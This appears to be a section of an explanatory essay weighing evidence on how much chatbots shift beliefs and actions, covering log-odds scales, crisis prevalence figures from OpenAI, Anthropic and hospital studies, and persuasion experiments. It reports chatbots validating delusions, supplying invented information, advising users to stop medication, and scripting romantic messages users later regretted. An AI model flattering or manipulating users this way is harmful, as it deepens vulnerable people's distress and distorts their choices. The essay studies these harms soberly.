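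Measuring in log-odds does not always make agreement look more influential. The third row is roughly what happened in *Just the Facts*, where an AI argued against theories that people firmly believed. That change is slightly smaller than the top row's in points but larger in log-odds, because log-odds magnify any movement near either end of the belief scale, including movement away from certainty.

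When ratings are probabilities, log-odds are the better scale for measuring how much evidence it would take to undo a change. If each opposing report cuts a person's odds by a third, as in the vaccine model, one or two reports would undo the first change and about six would undo the second.

Points are a better measure when the consequences grow in proportion to belief. A ticket that pays £100 if a claim is true is worth £13.60 more to someone who goes from 55% to 68.6%, and £9 more to someone who goes from 90% to 99%. Points also suit most political experiments, because someone who rates their support for a policy at 80 out of 100 isn't saying the policy is 80% likely to be true.

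The main weakness of log-odds, as the last row of the table shows, is that they make small changes near the end of the scale look large. Measured this way, a participant who moves a slider from 98 to 99 has changed more than the average participant in the top row, and one who reaches 100 has changed by an infinite amount. The 0.58 is also approximate, because it comes from average ratings and not from each participant's own change in log-odds.

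### Averages and extremes

Experimenters average the effect over everyone they assign to a conversation, including people whose beliefs hardly changed. Crisis cases, such as those in the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, become known because something terrible happened.

Swapping the two methods could reverse the ranking. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, about one in six people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more. A journalist who interviewed only those people might conclude that AI overturns beliefs easily. If an agreeable chatbot took one user in 10,000 from 10% to 99% sure of a delusion and left everyone else unchanged, the average shift would be less than a hundredth of a point, and an experimenter would report no effect.

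The average effect is the right summary for an election, where many small shifts can change the result, but a poor one for rare catastrophes. For those, people need to know how many users are affected and how many of them would have been fine without the chatbot.

### How common are the warning signs?

Two AI companies have searched their own users' conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

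Two other teams searched medical records. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study in which Olsen and colleagues looked for mentions of chatbots in psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025. The newest figures come from a study of patients from December 2022 to April 2026 by Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, described in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

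| Group | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users active in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| ChatGPT users active in a given week | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT users active in a given week | Signs of unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Conversations with Claude | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
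| Conversations with Claude | Signs that the user's view of reality was in fact distorted | 0.048% |
| 53,974 Danish psychiatric patients | Notes compatible with harm from a chatbot (38 patients) | 0.07% |
| 215,712 Vanderbilt mental health patients | Psychosis linked to chatbot use (28 patients) | 0.013% |

Three of these shares are nearly identical, but that is a coincidence, because they count different things in different groups.

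The ChatGPT figures describe the state users were in, regardless of what the chatbot said to them. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu cites them alongside the company's claim of 800 million weekly users. At that scale, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low rates considerably. If its system wrongly flagged three healthy users in every 10,000, false alarms would make up more than 40% of the 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania.

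The Claude figures come closer to measuring what the chatbot did. Sharma and colleagues had an AI model rate each conversation, and "severe" meant, for instance, that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. The lower figure, 0.048%, covers conversations in which users appeared to have adopted the distorted view, for example by acting on it. That figure is probably too low, because many users would never report what they did. The AI's ratings are also only roughly accurate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

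Averaging over all conversations also hides how much the risk varies by topic. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the share was about 8%.

The hospital figures are low partly because nobody asked patients about chatbots systematically. In Denmark, staff mentioned chatbots in the notes of only 126 patients. Of the 38 whose notes suggested harm, 11 had delusions and six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example for company or to learn about their illness. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the research, told Aarhus University that the cases were "the tip of the iceberg". He also thought part of the increase over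 time came from staff becoming more aware of the technology.

### Did the chatbots cause the harm?

We can't tell from these shares how many people chatbots made ill, because distress also leads people to chatbots. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveys find that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health. A person becoming manic may sleep less and have more time at night to talk to a chatbot. Heavy use would then come before the breakdown without having caused it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that compulsive use, lost sleep and social withdrawal may all precede a marked deterioration.

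Sceptics can draw several arguments from the Vanderbilt records. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 cases, and rarely that it had set off new ones. They also found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but whose records showed no sign that they had used it. A delusion can therefore be about AI even when the person has never used a chatbot.

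John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news reports, but it never came. This is good evidence against a large epidemic but weaker evidence against a small number of severe cases, because 28 patients over more than three years would be hard to notice in a hospital system that treated over 200,000.

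Other causes often act alongside the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and did not consider it the main cause. Another patient's delusions cleared after treatment in hospital, then returned three months later. By then she had stopped taking antipsychotic medication and restarted prescription stimulants, and she was still using chatbots heavily. It is not possible to tell from her relapse which of these mattered most.

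One argument for a larger role is that worsening an existing illness can do enormous harm. Someone with a vague suspicion may manage at home for years, or never become ill enough to need a doctor. If a chatbot turns that suspicion into a conviction and the person ends up in hospital, the chatbot's contribution can be large even though the symptom already existed. The term "amplifier" describes what clinicians think the chatbot did, but not how much difference it made.

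Of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but showed no sign of using it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot may have the most influence at that point, before the person has settled on an explanation. But people in a first episode also tend to be young, and young people probably use chatbots more, which could also explain the difference.

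The timing of the cases offers some further support. Twenty-four of the 28 came after OpenAI's May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. About 23 of the study's 40 months fell after that release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. Growth in chatbot use or doctors starting to ask about it could also explain the extra cases.

Unlike the records, experiments prove that an AI can make ordinary people more confident in a false claim. In some crisis cases, chatbots also gave instructions that users do not seem to have proposed, such as to stop taking medication. Together, these findings make it hard to believe that chatbots merely reflect an illness in every case. No one knows how often a strange idea leads to a breakdown because of a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence can suggest ways in which chatbots might worsen psychosis,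 but cannot establish that they do. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, similarly describes the link between problematic chatbot use and mental health symptoms as a correlation.

Even if chatbots caused only a small share of mental health crises, many people could be affected. If chatbots caused the symptoms of 1% of the ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, that would be 5,600 people. The 1% is an illustration, and the true share could be much lower or higher.

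A developer could learn more without exposing anyone to a chatbot designed to do harm. It could give a safer model to randomly chosen users first, then compare their later crises with those of users still waiting for it. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in mental health conversations by about 65%, but it gives no figures on whether fewer users became ill.

### Changing minds and prompting action

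Measuring behaviour gives a different ranking from measuring opinion. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. A chatbot tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs, while a control group talked to a chatbot about something neutral, such as recycling. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. Signing required participants to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the campaign.

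The persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants also became more supportive of the petitions, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

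These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not people, so they don't show that individuals signed regardless of their opinions. Also, with only eight strategies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

The results for facts are more convincing. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of the eight ways to gain signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Signing rose by 21.2 points when the chatbot asked people to plan when, where and how they would act, by 20.6 when it led them through a series of growing commitments, and by 23.7 when it could combine all the strategies. In both experiments, the versions that people said taught them the most also changed opinions the most, but they did not gain more signatures.

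Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mainly among those who had. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether ceiling effects could explain this difference and concluded that they could not. A researcher who measures only opinions would therefore find influence mainly on people who were not already supporters, and could miss a chatbot that gets supporters to act.

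This is the clearest experimental evidence that influence can be stronger on people who already agree. However, it is evidence about arguing for people's existing views and making a specific request, not about validation alone. Nobody tested whether people would sign after a chatbot simply told them they were right. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and other low-effort acts follow a different pattern. In the conspiracy experiments, people came to believe a theory more without becoming clearly more willing to post about it.

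Chatbots can affect what people do without changing any belief. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner or interest, and it wrote complete messages and told them when to send them. These exchanges often ran to more than 50 turns, and users appeared to send the messages almost unchanged. Some later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Signs of this kind of harm appeared in 0.018% of conversations. An attitude scale would show no change, because the user wanted to impress the other person both before and after the conversation.

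### Forced and chosen exposure

Persuasion experiments may overstate the influence of opposing chatbots because they pay people to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their participants gave a degree of "captive attention" that would be hard to get outside a paid survey. They suspect that getting people to engage is a bigger obstacle to prompting political action than finding the right technique.

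Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) analyzed the conversations from the original 2024 conspiracy experiments. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, they report that resistance was central to the conversations with people most invested in their theories. Some called the chatbot naive for trusting official sources, and one wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Outside a study, that person would probably have ended the conversation much earlier.

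Wardle and colleagues argue that such conversations may have strengthened some participants' beliefs, which an average would conceal. Angry messages alone can't establish this, since people can dislike an argument and still give it some weight. The chatbot also opposed people's beliefs gently. It often asked open questions, affirmed what people had written and summarised their views, as counsellors do in motivational interviewing, without being told to. A blunter chatbot might have put off more participants.

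People do choose conversations in which a chatbot supports them. Sharma and colleagues found that validation was the most common mechanism in Claude conversations with potential to distort a user's view of reality, and that users most often sought out the distorted claims and built on them. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average. People who rate replies may not be typical, but their ratings suggest that many users would return for similar conversations.

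Willingness to take part can reverse a ranking that rests on the effect of a single conversation:

average shift among everyone offered a chatbot = share who use it × average shift among those users

If an opposing chatbot moves its users by ten points but only five people in 100 would talk to it, the average shift among all 100 is half a point. An agreeing chatbot that moves its users by two points would produce a larger average shift, 1.2 points, if 60 of the 100 would talk to it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured both kinds of chatbot in this way. Repeated use would widen the gap only if the effect of agreement accumulates, and the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues did not find that it does.

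The objection has limits. Experimenters also pay people to talk to agreeing chatbots, so captive attention could inflate both kinds of result, though probably more for opposing chatbots. Experiments can also understate influence, because they are short, tend to use low-stakes topics and rarely let a chatbot retain information about a participant. Some participants who could choose a chatbot picked the one that challenged them, so not everyone avoids disagreement.

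When people choose whether to use a chatbot, it is also harder to tell what effect the chatbot had. People who seek out an agreeable chatbot may differ from those who don't, and may already have been growing more certain of their beliefs. To address this, researchers could randomly offer people a chatbot, leave them free to ignore it or quit, and measure everyone who received the offer. The result would reflect both the effect of the conversation and people's willingness to have it.
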